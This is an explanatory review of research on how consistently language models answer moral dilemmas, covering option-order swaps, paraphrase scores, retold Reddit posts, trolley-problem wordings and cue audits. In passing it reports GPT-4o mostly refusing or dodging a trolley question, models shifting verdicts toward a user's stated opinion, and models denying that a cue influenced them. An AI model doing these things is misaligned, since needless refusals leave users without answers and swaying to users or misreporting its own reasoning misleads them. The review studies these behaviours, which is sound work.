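Llama-3.1-70B gave the same answer under all 16 forms in only 12.6% of the dilemmas. This figure adds little to the separate rates, though it looks much worse. A model that gave its preferred answer 88% of the time under each form, independently, would give the same answer under all 16 in about 13% of dilemmas. Its answers under any two forms would differ about 21% of the time, which is also Llama-3.1-70B's average change rate across both sets of labels.

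Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the ability to reason morally about dilemmas, but their results for individual attributes suggest a milder conclusion. For each of six attributes, they picked out about 1,000 dilemmas in which the two groups differed only in that attribute. They counted a dilemma as flipped unless the model gave the same answer to all three prompts, so random answers would flip 75% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B flipped 70% of the dilemmas that set men against women, and 16% of those that set people against pets. A model that values men's and women's lives equally has no basis for choosing consistently between them, so it would flip close to 75% of those dilemmas.

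The same criterion applies to the dilemmas about people and pets. Five of the seven variations changed the answers to only 4 to 7% of them. Exchanging the labels changed 54%, which is the familiar problem with labels. Asking which case was better "for you" changed 31%, far more than the other changes of wording. That question is about the interests of whoever is answering, while the original was about driving, so a changed answer isn't clearly a fault.

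### Paraphrases and the rules behind the answers

Forced choices can match even when the reasons behind them don't. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, designed a score that compares the rules behind a model's answers. It works in four steps:

1. A language model, Vicuna-13B, writes five paraphrases of a moral question. An automatic filter keeps those that differ in wording but are close in meaning.
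2. The model under test answers each paraphrase in its own words.
3. A language model reads each question and answer and infers a "rule of thumb" from them, such as "You should be honest with your family". The tested model doesn't state the rule itself.
4. Another program turns each rule into a list of numbers, so that rules with similar meanings get similar numbers, and calculates the similarity $s_{ij}$ of every pair.

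The score then combines two quantities. One is $D$, the average distance between the rules, where distance is $1-s_{ij}$. The other is the entropy of each rule's share of the total similarity:

$$\text{SaGE} = 1 - D\cdot\frac{-\sum_i p_i\log p_i}{\log n}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sum_j s_{ij}}{\sum_k\sum_j s_{kj}}$$

where $n$ is the number of rules. This version takes $D$ from a related paper, *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (2024). Bonagiri and colleagues print the average similarity in its place, which would give the worst score to a model whose rules were identical.

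Suppose four of five rules are identical and the fifth has a similarity of 0.2 to each of the others. The average distance is 0.32, the entropy term is 0.98 and the score is 0.69. The average similarity is 0.68, so the entropy term makes hardly any difference. A score of 0.69 doesn't mean that 69% of the answers agree.

Comparing the rules can reveal a disagreement that counting matching choices would miss. Suppose a model answers two paraphrases by recommending confronting the brother, but argues in one answer that families shouldn't keep secrets and in the other that people deserve a chance to put things right themselves. The two rules would lead to different advice if the brother refused to confess.

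Bonagiri and colleagues applied the score to 11 models, all now outdated, using about 50,000 paraphrased questions. They calculated it from the models' answers as well as from the inferred rules.

| Model | Score from answers | Score from rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.681 | 0.478 |
| GPT-4 | 0.641 | 0.438 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.595 | 0.575 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.405 | 0.407 |

GPT-3.5 had the most consistent answers of all 11 models, but Llama-2-13B had the most consistent rules. Perhaps the GPT models gave similar advice for different reasons. Their answers may also have each mentioned several considerations, and the rule-writing model may have picked a different one each time. Inferring the rule twice from the same answer would show how much of the variation comes from the rule-writing. The researchers acknowledge that the rule-writing step can be inconsistent.

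To check the score, the researchers had human annotators judge whether pairs of answers to 500 questions meant the same thing. These judgments had a correlation of 0.59 with the score based on inferred rules and 0.56 with the score based on answers, a small difference. Because the annotators compared only answers, the check doesn't show that the inferred rules were the models' reasons. When the researchers put a human-written rule into the prompt, GPT-3.5's score rose from 0.438 to 0.548, so part of the inconsistency came from leaving the model to find its own rule.

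### The same story in another voice

Real accounts of quarrels leave more room for tone than short moral questions do. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", then had four other models judge the originals and the rewrites. Changes to trivial details made little difference, but retelling the story changed about a quarter of the verdicts.

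One of the two retellings told the story in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person", and changed 27.3% of verdicts. The other kept "I", removed the forum's language and ended with "Am I at fault?", and it still changed 21.3%. The switch from "I" to the third person therefore can't be the main cause of the changed verdicts.

The change in the question is a more likely explanation. Someone can be at fault in a quarrel without being an asshole, so the forum's question and the neutral one can have different answers. The verdicts also shifted as this explanation would predict, from blaming one person toward blaming both or neither. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found the core conflict intact in all of them, but posts that describe the same conflict can still ask different things about it. The researchers also adapted the judging instructions to each format,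 which may have added to the difference.

Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers usually put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that such choices matter more than anything in the story. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because they tested the instructions on a sample with a larger share of cases whose verdicts change easily than the set used for the retellings. The sample had equal numbers of four verdicts, while more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed only the other person, and those were by far the most stable.

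Near-ties explain part of the instability here too. The researchers gave each model 200 unchanged posts 15 times each and measured how much its verdicts varied. The estimated chance that a rewrite would change a model's verdict was 15 to 25% for posts on which its verdicts hardly varied, and 35 to 55% for posts on which they varied a lot.

### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice the one, and concluded that reasoning makes models more utilitarian.

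Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with other wordings. The original prompt was "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked for "Yes or No". One variant reversed this to "No or Yes", another described the scenario instead of naming it, and another asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Each model answered each variant 100 times. The table gives the percentage of "Yes" replies.

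| Wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| "No or Yes" | 14 | 88 | 100 | 94 |
| Scenario described | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| "Permissible?" | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

GPT-4o's low figures mostly reflect refusals and unclear answers, which made up 69% of its responses under the original wording. Only 17% were "No". Himmelreich attributes this to the phrase "Should I", which may trigger refusals because it asks for advice. But when the prompt described the scenario and kept "Should I", GPT-4o answered "Yes" 100% of the time. It apparently avoided answering only when the prompt both asked for advice and required it to recall the scenario from memory.

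By the criterion, neither change leaves the question quite the same. A description states facts that a name only implies, and an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. GPT-4o-mini's answers to the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge, might be an example of the second difference. It said "Yes" 7% of the time when asked "Should I" in the original prompt and 92% of the time when asked whether pushing was permissible. Those answers are compatible, but GPT-4o-mini's "Yes" is weak evidence of its judgment, because on the trolley problem it kept saying "Yes" even when the prompt reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No".

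The reverse pattern would be incoherent, because anyone who should push must also be permitted to. The reasoning model o3 came close to it. When the prompt described the scenario, 43% of its replies said that the user should push, but when the prompt only named the scenario, just 9% called pushing permissible. A prompt that described the scenario and asked whether pushing is permissible would show whether o3 contradicts itself or whether the missing description caused the difference.

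Himmelreich also found that the same version of GPT-4o answered "Yes" to the original trolley prompt 30% of the time on March 5, 2026, and 14% of the time nine days later. A researcher who tested a different wording on each date would have mistaken this change for an effect of the wording.

### Bad smells and the weather

An unrelated passage adds text without changing the facts of the dilemma or the question. Shaw and colleagues selected 30 such passages from a database of short emotional stories and reworded them to address the reader as "you". Ten were pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant. They also took 30 pictures from a similar collection. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, which could excuse someone from ordinary duties. They used the MoralChoice scenarios and 500 short questions about whether everyday actions are wrong.

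On those questions, unpleasant passages raised the probability that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered "It's wrong" by more than 20 points compared with no passage and more than 15 points compared with a neutral one. The second comparison is better evidence that the unpleasantness mattered, because both prompts began with an unrelated passage. The passages were much longer than the questions, averaging 941 characters against 57. They had no significant effect on GPT-4.1's answers to these questions. Pictures shifted the MoralChoice results of the two models tested with them by less than two points on average.

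Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made the effect larger in some of them. Reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. In one reasoning trace, Qwen3-4B considered an untidy roommate from the passage and suggested that "maybe the user is in a bad mood". The user's mood is relevant if the question is what that person is likely to do, and a model could read the usual MoralChoice question, "Which of the following would you do?", that way. Asking what the person ought to do would remove this ambiguity.

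Tennant and colleagues found no such effect in four much stronger models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. They simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas. In each conversation, the user described a case, gave one argument for an action and one against it, and asked what to do. The models answered freely, and another model rated each answer from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do). Remarks about the weather did not change the average ratings.

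New facts did change the models' ratings. In one conversation, a model had advised a guest to expose unethical practices at a resort, and the guest replied that there was no WiFi and only two hours left. On everyday dilemmas, facts like these changed the average rating by up to 0.66, so the models were not simply repeating their earlier answers. Where the average stayed the same, ratings of individual dilemmas could still have risen and fallen. A remark about the weather is also a much weaker distraction than a long unpleasant story.

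### Pressure toward one answer

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, deliberately pushed models toward one answer. They asked each question without a cue, with a cue for option A and with a matching cue for option B. Cues included "I personally would prefer to save" one group, a survey result, and three example answers that favored the group. If $f_0(A)$ is how often a model chooses A without a cue and $f_A(A)$ how often it does so with a cue for A, the effect is

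$$\Delta_A = f_A(A) - f_0(A)$$

and the effect of a cue for B is calculated the same way.

The audit covered five model families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, with and without reasoning.

| Task | Average shift with a cue | Shift when the plain prompt was repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two groups to save from death | 15.0 points | 1.1 points |
| BBQ, questions about social stereotypes | 17.7 points | 1.7 points |
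| DailyDilemmas, everyday conflicts of values | 12.3 points | 2.5 points |

In an extreme case, DeepSeek without reasoning chose one answer to a set of questions about age 47% of the time. Adding one sentence about what "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favor raised that to 95%, and adding the opposite sentence instead lowered it to 2%.

These figures measure the influence of cues, not failures to recognize the same question, because a cue adds something that may count as a reason. A user's wish can reasonably settle a choice between options that a model treats as equal, and a sentence about what a good assistant would do is close to an instruction. Answers should stay entirely unchanged only when a cue deserves no weight. Blandfort and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't establish which shifts are acceptable.

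Pairing the cues shows whether a model is easier to push one way than the other, which a plain rewording can't. In the first two tasks, this was true in about 40% of the cases where a model had shown no preference. The imbalance can be a good thing. In one set of questions, the models tended to associate bad traits with poor people, but were much easier to steer away from that stereotype than further toward it.

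Some cues also backfired, and in the task about saving lives, 17.7% of the significant effects went against the cue. In 78% of the trials the researchers examined where a cue had significantly backfired, the models identified the cue when asked afterwards but denied that it had affected them. Blandfort and colleagues treat these denials as inconsistent with the models' behavior. That is true across many trials, but if a cue moved the choice rate by only about 15 points, most single choices would have been the same without it, and in those trials the denial may be true.

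Claiming to be in the right can backfire, as an example from Van Nuenen and Sachdeva shows. A man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea and asked the forum whether he was wrong. Three of the four models answered that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four answered that he was at fault. The facts of the quarrel were the same, but the man now appeared to have no doubts, which a reader might fairly hold against him.

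In the task about saving lives, reasoning reduced the effect of emotional appeals, role-play and stated preferences by 65% on average, but more than tripled the effect of the example answers. In their reasoning traces, the models often took the examples as evidence of a hidden rule they were supposed to follow.

### Forced answers, open answers and two views of stability

In *Political compass or spinning arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) doubted that forced choices reveal a model's opinions, since people seldom give chatbots multiple-choice surveys. They introduced tests that let models answer freely. Oh and Demberg summarize the results as showing that a model may respond differently when asked "Do you support X?" than when asked to imagine that X has happened and say how to handle it. On this view, if the answers shift, the survey never measured a stable opinion.

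Moore and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion the same year, finding models fairly consistent on many value-laden questions, though Shaw and colleagues note that inconsistencies remained on controversial topics. On this view, a model can have a stable tendency that some prompts obscure.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they came from different changes to the wording. Someone can oppose keeping the brother's secret and still have advice for a woman who has already kept it, so a question about support and a question about what to do next can have different answers. Moore and colleagues used paraphrases that stayed closer to the original questions, and removed the few whose meaning had shifted.

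Later work supports Röttger and colleagues on the answer format. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva let models give free-form advice instead of choosing from fixed verdicts, the share of replies blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The judgments changed along with the format, and disagreements over how to sort the replies can't easily explain the drop, since two human annotators agreed 88.7% of the time on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all. Huang's results point the other way, because free answers and balanced yes-or-no questions produced much the same ranking of the dilemmas. However, Huang still asked the models for a single action, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave them no instructions.

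The best later evidence for Moore and colleagues' view is that trivial edits had little effect on the Reddit verdicts and that frontier models ignored the remarks about the weather. Delaflor, Delgado Solorzano and Toxtli (2025), in *Can We Trust Them?*, tested 24 models on 70 ethical vignettes with varied contexts and framing, and also found that larger models were generally more consistent.

Models can also be inconsistent when they answer freely. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the order of the arguments for and against an action, the models reversed their recommendation in 13 to 22% of cases, depending on the model. The last argument tended to have more influence, mainly when the two came in separate messages. When the user stated an opinion, the average ratings of the Gemini and GPT models moved toward it by 2 to 6.5% of the scale, while Claude's did not change significantly. The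 researchers ran each conversation only once, so some of the reversals may be due to chance. Giving the same models several paraphrases of each dilemma, with both forced and free answers and repeated runs, would separate the effects of wording, answer format and chance.

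## What agreement says about a model's ability

Many researchers treat agreement between prompts as a test of skill. Yuan and colleagues wrote that it indicates how well a model understands the task, and they took the high rates of the leading models as a sign of "superior capability". Since even those models agreed across all four prompts on only about 60 to 80% of dilemmas, they concluded that current models don't adequately comprehend different formulations of the same moral decision. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

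1. A model that understands two forms of a dilemma answers both alike.
2. Larger and newer models, which are more capable in other ways, agree with themselves more often.
3. So the agreement rate measures ability.

Even if understanding always produced agreement, agreement could have other causes. The trend across models is supposed to show that agreement does indicate understanding. Yuan and colleagues also wrote that agreement reflects a model's confidence in its choices, but confidence differs from understanding, since someone can understand a question and still have no firm answer.

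### Understanding without agreement

A model that understands every prompt can still contradict itself. At temperature 0, it picks the same action in the direct and reversed prompts only if its stance $s$ is larger than its combined pull $b$ toward the first place and the letter A, ignoring their signs, so

$$\text{agreement rate} = \text{share of dilemmas in which } |s| > |b|$$

Suppose two models both have a pull of one point, and their stances on a set of dilemmas follow a bell curve centered on zero. If the standard deviation of the stances is five points for the first model and one point for the second, their agreement rates are 84% and 32%. Both models may understand every word of the dilemmas, and if the dilemmas are evenly balanced, the second model may be the better judge of them.

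People who understand moral questions very well also change their answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups a series of hypothetical moral cases in different orders. The order shifted the philosophers' judgments about as much as those of the comparison groups.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) looked for some kind of expertise or reflection that would reduce the effect of order on moral judgments. They surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The cases included Switch, a version of the trolley problem, and Push, a version of the footbridge dilemma. When Switch came first, 24% of the participants rated the two actions as equally good or bad, compared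 with 45% when Push came first.

The effect was no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the trolley problem or said they had a stable opinion about it. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were encouraged to consider other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order affected their answers just as much. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed these findings.

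Case order differs from option order. Someone who reads Push before Switch answers two different questions and may adjust the second answer to fit the first. This can be reasonable, because comparing Switch with a similar case may reveal something about it. When a researcher swaps the options in a prompt, the prompt still contains a single dilemma with the same two actions, and there is no earlier answer to match. The model therefore has less justification than the philosophers for changing its recommendation. To copy their experiment, a researcher would have to put two dilemmas into one conversation and vary which came first.

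Another part of the 2015 study tested something closer to rewording. Participants chose between a program that would certainly save some of the people threatened by a disaster and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Among the philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options stated how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when the options stated how many would die. Each philosopher saw only one wording first, so nobody knows which individuals would have switched. But if the two groups were comparable, at least 47% would have switched, so their agreement rate between the two wordings could be at most 53%.

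One objection is that the two wordings aren't equivalent, because "200 people will be saved" may mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the same pattern should have appeared when participants saw the wording in their second case, but there the answers moved closer to an even split.

These studies show that someone can understand a moral question, and know a great deal about it, and still answer it differently depending on how it is presented. They don't show that models do at least as well as people, a question Wasson and colleagues describe as unsettled.

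### Agreement without understanding

A model can also answer consistently for poor reasons. For example, a model that always picks the action that sounds more honest will choose "come clean" over "keep the secret" in either order. If it can also turn that choice into a "yes" or "no", it will give four matching answers to every dilemma between truth and loyalty. Agreement alone would not distinguish it from a model that had weighed the brother's trust against what his wife deserves to know.

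The models that Yuan and colleagues tested probably did more than look for honest-sounding words, since a model that did only that would have ignored an instruction to put loyalty first. When a prompt ranked the value a model had rejected above the one it had chosen, the models followed the ranking almost perfectly in dilemmas between truth and loyalty, but only about 60% of the time in dilemmas between the individual and the community.

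A researcher could also look for such a rule by changing how each action sounds without changing the action itself. Confronting the brother might become "She humiliates her brother by demanding a confession", and keeping the secret might become "She stays true to her brother and says nothing". If a model recommended confronting him in the original wording but keeping the secret in the new wording, it would be responding at least partly to tone.

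### Do larger and newer models agree more?

Yuan and colleagues found that larger and newer models generally agreed more across prompts, most clearly in the Llama, Qwen and Yi families. Llama-2-70B, Qwen2-72B and Yi-1.5-34B all reached the study's cutoff of 47.4% agreement across all four prompts, while every smaller model from the same three series fell short.

The same cutoff gives the opposite result in two other families. Mixtral-8x22B, the largest of the three Mistral AI models, fell below it, while Mixtral-8x7B and Mistral-7B did not. Claude 3 Sonnet also fell below it, while Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic sold as the smaller model, did not. Mistral-7B's position is uncertain because it gave so many invalid answers.

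Zhou and colleagues found only a weak relation between model size and consistency. Llama-2-7b did better overall than Llama-2-70b, which has ten times as many parameters. The table shows how often each model kept its choice under their three swaps. The averages are calculated separately, without the paper's correction for bias.

| What changes | Clear scenarios, 7b | Clear scenarios, 70b | Ambiguous scenarios, 7b | Ambiguous scenarios, 70b |
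|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place and letter (text swap) | 75.4% | 88.2% | 35.6% | 20.9% |
| Letter only (label swap) | 96.7% | 88.1% | 59.3% | 11.8% |
| Place only (line swap) | 83.0% | 54.0% | 60.3% | 90.6% |
| Average | 85.0% | 76.8% | 51.7% | 41.1% |

The smaller 7b model scores higher on average, but the larger one scores higher on the ordinary reversal in clear scenarios. The larger model's preference for one letter accounts for its uneven scores in ambiguous scenarios. The result is a good counterexample to the idea that scores simply rise with model size, but it doesn't show that the 7b model understood the scenarios better.

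More training data didn't reliably help either. Llama-3-8b was trained on about seven times as much data as Llama-2-7b. Under the ordinary reversal, it did better in clear scenarios (86.0% against 75.4%) but slightly worse in ambiguous ones (32.9% against 35.6%).

These models are all old now, but more recent evidence doesn't support the trend either. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang found that the biases of ten frontier models didn't consistently rise or fall with release date or scale. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest apparent bias, while the newer GPT-5.6 Luna had the largest verdict attachment. Companies don't publish the sizes of most such models, so the finding is more certain for age than for size. Huang also mentions a study of tag questions, such as "isn't it?", that reports a trend across generations.

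Even a perfect trend would not explain why larger models' answers agreed more often. Larger models may understand the prompts better, or they may have stronger preferences. By the formula above, a model's answers will agree more often if it favors the same actions by wider margins, even if its comprehension and its bias toward the first option stay the same. Newer models seem to have stronger preferences, since those that Sauter and Schirmer tested leaned much more clearly toward keeping the rule than the models of 2023 did.

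### Accuracy against order sensitivity

Exam questions offer a more direct check because researchers can measure ability separately by counting right answers. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, gave four models 1,140 questions from MMLU and 1,172 school science questions and rotated the options through every position. Their flip rate counts any change of answer across the rotations.

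| Model | MMLU, accuracy | MMLU, flip rate | Science, accuracy | Science, flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 94.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 89.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% | 30.0% |

Across these four models, higher accuracy mostly goes with fewer flips, which gives some support to judging a model's ability by how often its answers agree. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a model that picks the right answer in every rotation has no flips.

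Accuracy and stability did not move together when Hanna and Feng kept the model the same and changed how it answered. In their two-stage method, the model first writes an answer without seeing the options, and a language model then matches that answer to one of them. In a variant, the model sees the options while writing its answer, and a program matches the answer to an option by comparing the texts. The table shows the change on MMLU, in percentage points, compared with asking the model for a letter directly.

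| Model and method | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning before answering | +7.3 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, two-stage | −0.3 | −7.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning before answering | +6.5 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, options visible, matched by text | −15.1 | −2.1 |

GPT-4.1 mini answered much more consistently with the two-stage method, but its accuracy did not clearly change. Llama-3.1-8B got more questions right after reasoning, with no statistically significant change in its flip rate. Qwen2.5-7B became much less accurate, but its flip rate did not clearly change.

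A method can be perfectly stable when the options are reordered and still lose accuracy. In one method, the model writes an answer without seeing the options, and a program picks the option closest to it. The order of the options can't affect the result, so the flip rate is zero by construction, but accuracy fell sharply because the free answers often didn't resemble any option closely enough.

Moral dilemmas have no accuracy score that would reveal such a failure. If a new prompt raises a model's agreement rate, the model may have understood the dilemma better, or the prompt may only have hidden the order of the options or led the model to apply a cruder rule.

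### One model, two kinds of scenario

Comparing a model with itself avoids some of these difficulties. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the texts of the two actions, Mistral-7B kept its choice in 98.1% of the clear MoralChoice scenarios but in only 61.2% of the ambiguous ones, with the same labels and instructions in both. Mistral-7B could not have reached 98.1% without matching the letters to the actions, so a general inability to match them doesn't explain its trouble with ambiguous scenarios.

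Binding could still be less reliable when the actions are longer or harder to tell apart. But the other two swaps suggest a better explanation, which is that Mistral-7B preferred one letter and that this mattered mainly when it strongly favored neither action. In ambiguous scenarios, it kept its choice 86.0% of the time when only the places changed, but 50.7% of the time when only the letters did. Its probabilities for the two actions were also closer together in those scenarios than in clear ones.

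Another result from Zhou and colleagues seems to contradict this. Across ten open models, differences in a model's confidence accounted for less than 1% of the differences in its consistency, in both clear and ambiguous scenarios.

But confidence here means the probability a model gives to the letter it chose, which includes any bias toward that letter or its position. Gemma-2b was highly confident in both kinds of scenario, yet it changed its action in 68% of the ambiguous ones when the option texts were swapped. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, had low confidence throughout but kept its choice in 98.1% of the clear scenarios. A weak preference is enough to keep a model consistent if its bias toward a letter or position is even weaker. The near-tie explanation also predicts which dilemmas will make a given model change its answer, and comparing ten models' averages can't test that.

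### Why GPT-3.5 scored both 94.8% and 40.9%

Agreement rates are harder to compare across studies. GPT-3.5 kept its choice in 94.8% of Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas when the actions changed places, but in only 40.9% of Zhou and colleagues' ambiguous scenarios. The first figure is among the best in its study, and the second is lower than random guessing would produce.

The two studies differed in many ways:

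| | Yuan and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | 1,730, written by GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet | 680 from MoralChoice, written by researchers and an older OpenAI model |
| Question | What the person in the story should do | What "you" would do |
| Order of the prompt | Question, scenario, actions | Scenario, question, actions |
| Labels | "Action A" and "Action B" | "A" and "B" |
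| Actions | About 16 words each on average | Sometimes very short, such as "I assist in suicide" |

The studies may also have used different versions of the model, since OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times under the same name. Temperature and the method of reading the reply can't explain the gap, because both studies used temperature 0 and recorded GPT-3.5's written answer.

The choice of dilemmas is probably the main reason. With the same format, GPT-3.5 kept its choice 90.8% of the time in the clear MoralChoice scenarios and 40.9% in the ambiguous ones. Llama-3-70B shows a similar pattern, with 91.7% in Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas, 97.1% in the clear scenarios and 75.7% in the ambiguous ones. Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas are meant to set right against right, but both models' results on them were more like those for easy cases. This fits the suspicion that many of the dilemmas lean toward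 one option.

The format may explain some of the rest. Between the two sets of dilemmas, GPT-3.5's rate fell by 54 points and Llama-3-70B's by 16. GPT-3.5 may have had more near-ties between options, or a stronger tendency to choose a particular position or letter. The option labels may also matter, as they did in tests by Oh and Demberg and when Zhou and colleagues replaced A and B with C and D.

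Asking both sets of dilemmas in both formats would largely settle whether the dilemmas or the formats cause the difference in agreement rates between the two studies. If the rates changed with the format, a ranking of models from either study might depend on details as small as the word "Action" before a letter.

### What consistency adds to moral competence

An agreement rate might still be part of the evidence for a broader ability. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing them based on morally relevant considerations. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the researchers works, gives the example of a model that decides how to allocate organ transplants. The model could make acceptable decisions in every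 test case for reasons that would fail in the next one. The researchers therefore think proof of competence would be the "best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

On this definition, inconsistency is stronger evidence about a model's competence than consistency is. An action's place in a list isn't morally relevant, so a model that keeps choosing by place isn't showing competence in those dilemmas, however well it argues for its choices. The exception is a near-tie, where the moral considerations may not settle the matter. Keeping the same choice is only weak evidence of competence, because a model following a crude rule would do the same.

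Wasson and colleagues tested a different kind of consistency, called transitivity. If a model judges disloyalty worse than disrespect, and disrespect worse than unfairness, it should also judge disloyalty worse than unfairness. If it instead judges unfairness worse than disloyalty, its judgments form a cycle, and no ranking of the three wrongs is consistent with all of them.

Models choose with probabilities, so the researchers needed a rule for when a set of choices counts as transitive. They used three:

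- The weak utility model requires a single ranking that the model's choices follow at least 50% of the time in every pair.
- The high certainty model raises this to 90%.
- The general random utility model allows several rankings, as if the model drew one at random for each choice.

A model would fail the first test but pass the third if it ranked disloyalty as worse than disrespect, disrespect as worse than unfairness, and unfairness as worse than disloyalty, each 60% of the time.

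Of the 60 sets of choices (five models, six severity sets, two orders), 36 fit a single ranking at the 50% level, eight at the 90% level, and 13 fit a mixture of rankings. GPT-5.2 did best, with ten of its 12 sets fitting a single ranking, six of them at the 90% level.

If a model chose at random in each of the 21 pairs, its choices would form a ranking only about once in 400 sets. The 36 sets are therefore strong evidence that the choices had some structure, but the structure didn't have to be moral.

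The set in which reversing the options moved physical harm from the top of Grok's ranking nearly to the bottom shows why. The two rankings imply that 18 of the 21 choices flipped, so Grok gave the same number, "1" or "2", in both orders for each of those 18 pairs. If the pairs come from a fixed list, with the earlier principle always printed first, a model that always answers "1" will produce a flawless ranking that just copies the list's order.

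A transitivity test therefore needs to be paired with a reversal test, and even passing both doesn't establish this kind of competence. A model that always called the longer description worse would pass both, provided that no two descriptions had the same length. Wasson and colleagues note more generally that transitive choices are necessary for this competence but not sufficient, because a process without any moral content can produce them.

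A model may also fail the 90% test only because it is unsure, which can be the right attitude to a hard comparison. If it considers three violations about equally bad, its probabilities will be near 50%, and a slight bias can make its choices circular. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more orderly.

One firm ranking may not be the right goal. According to Wasson and colleagues, Haas and colleagues argue that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments. Such a model might properly rank loyalty higher for one person than for another, but it would have no reason to change its ranking just because a researcher swapped the order of the two descriptions.
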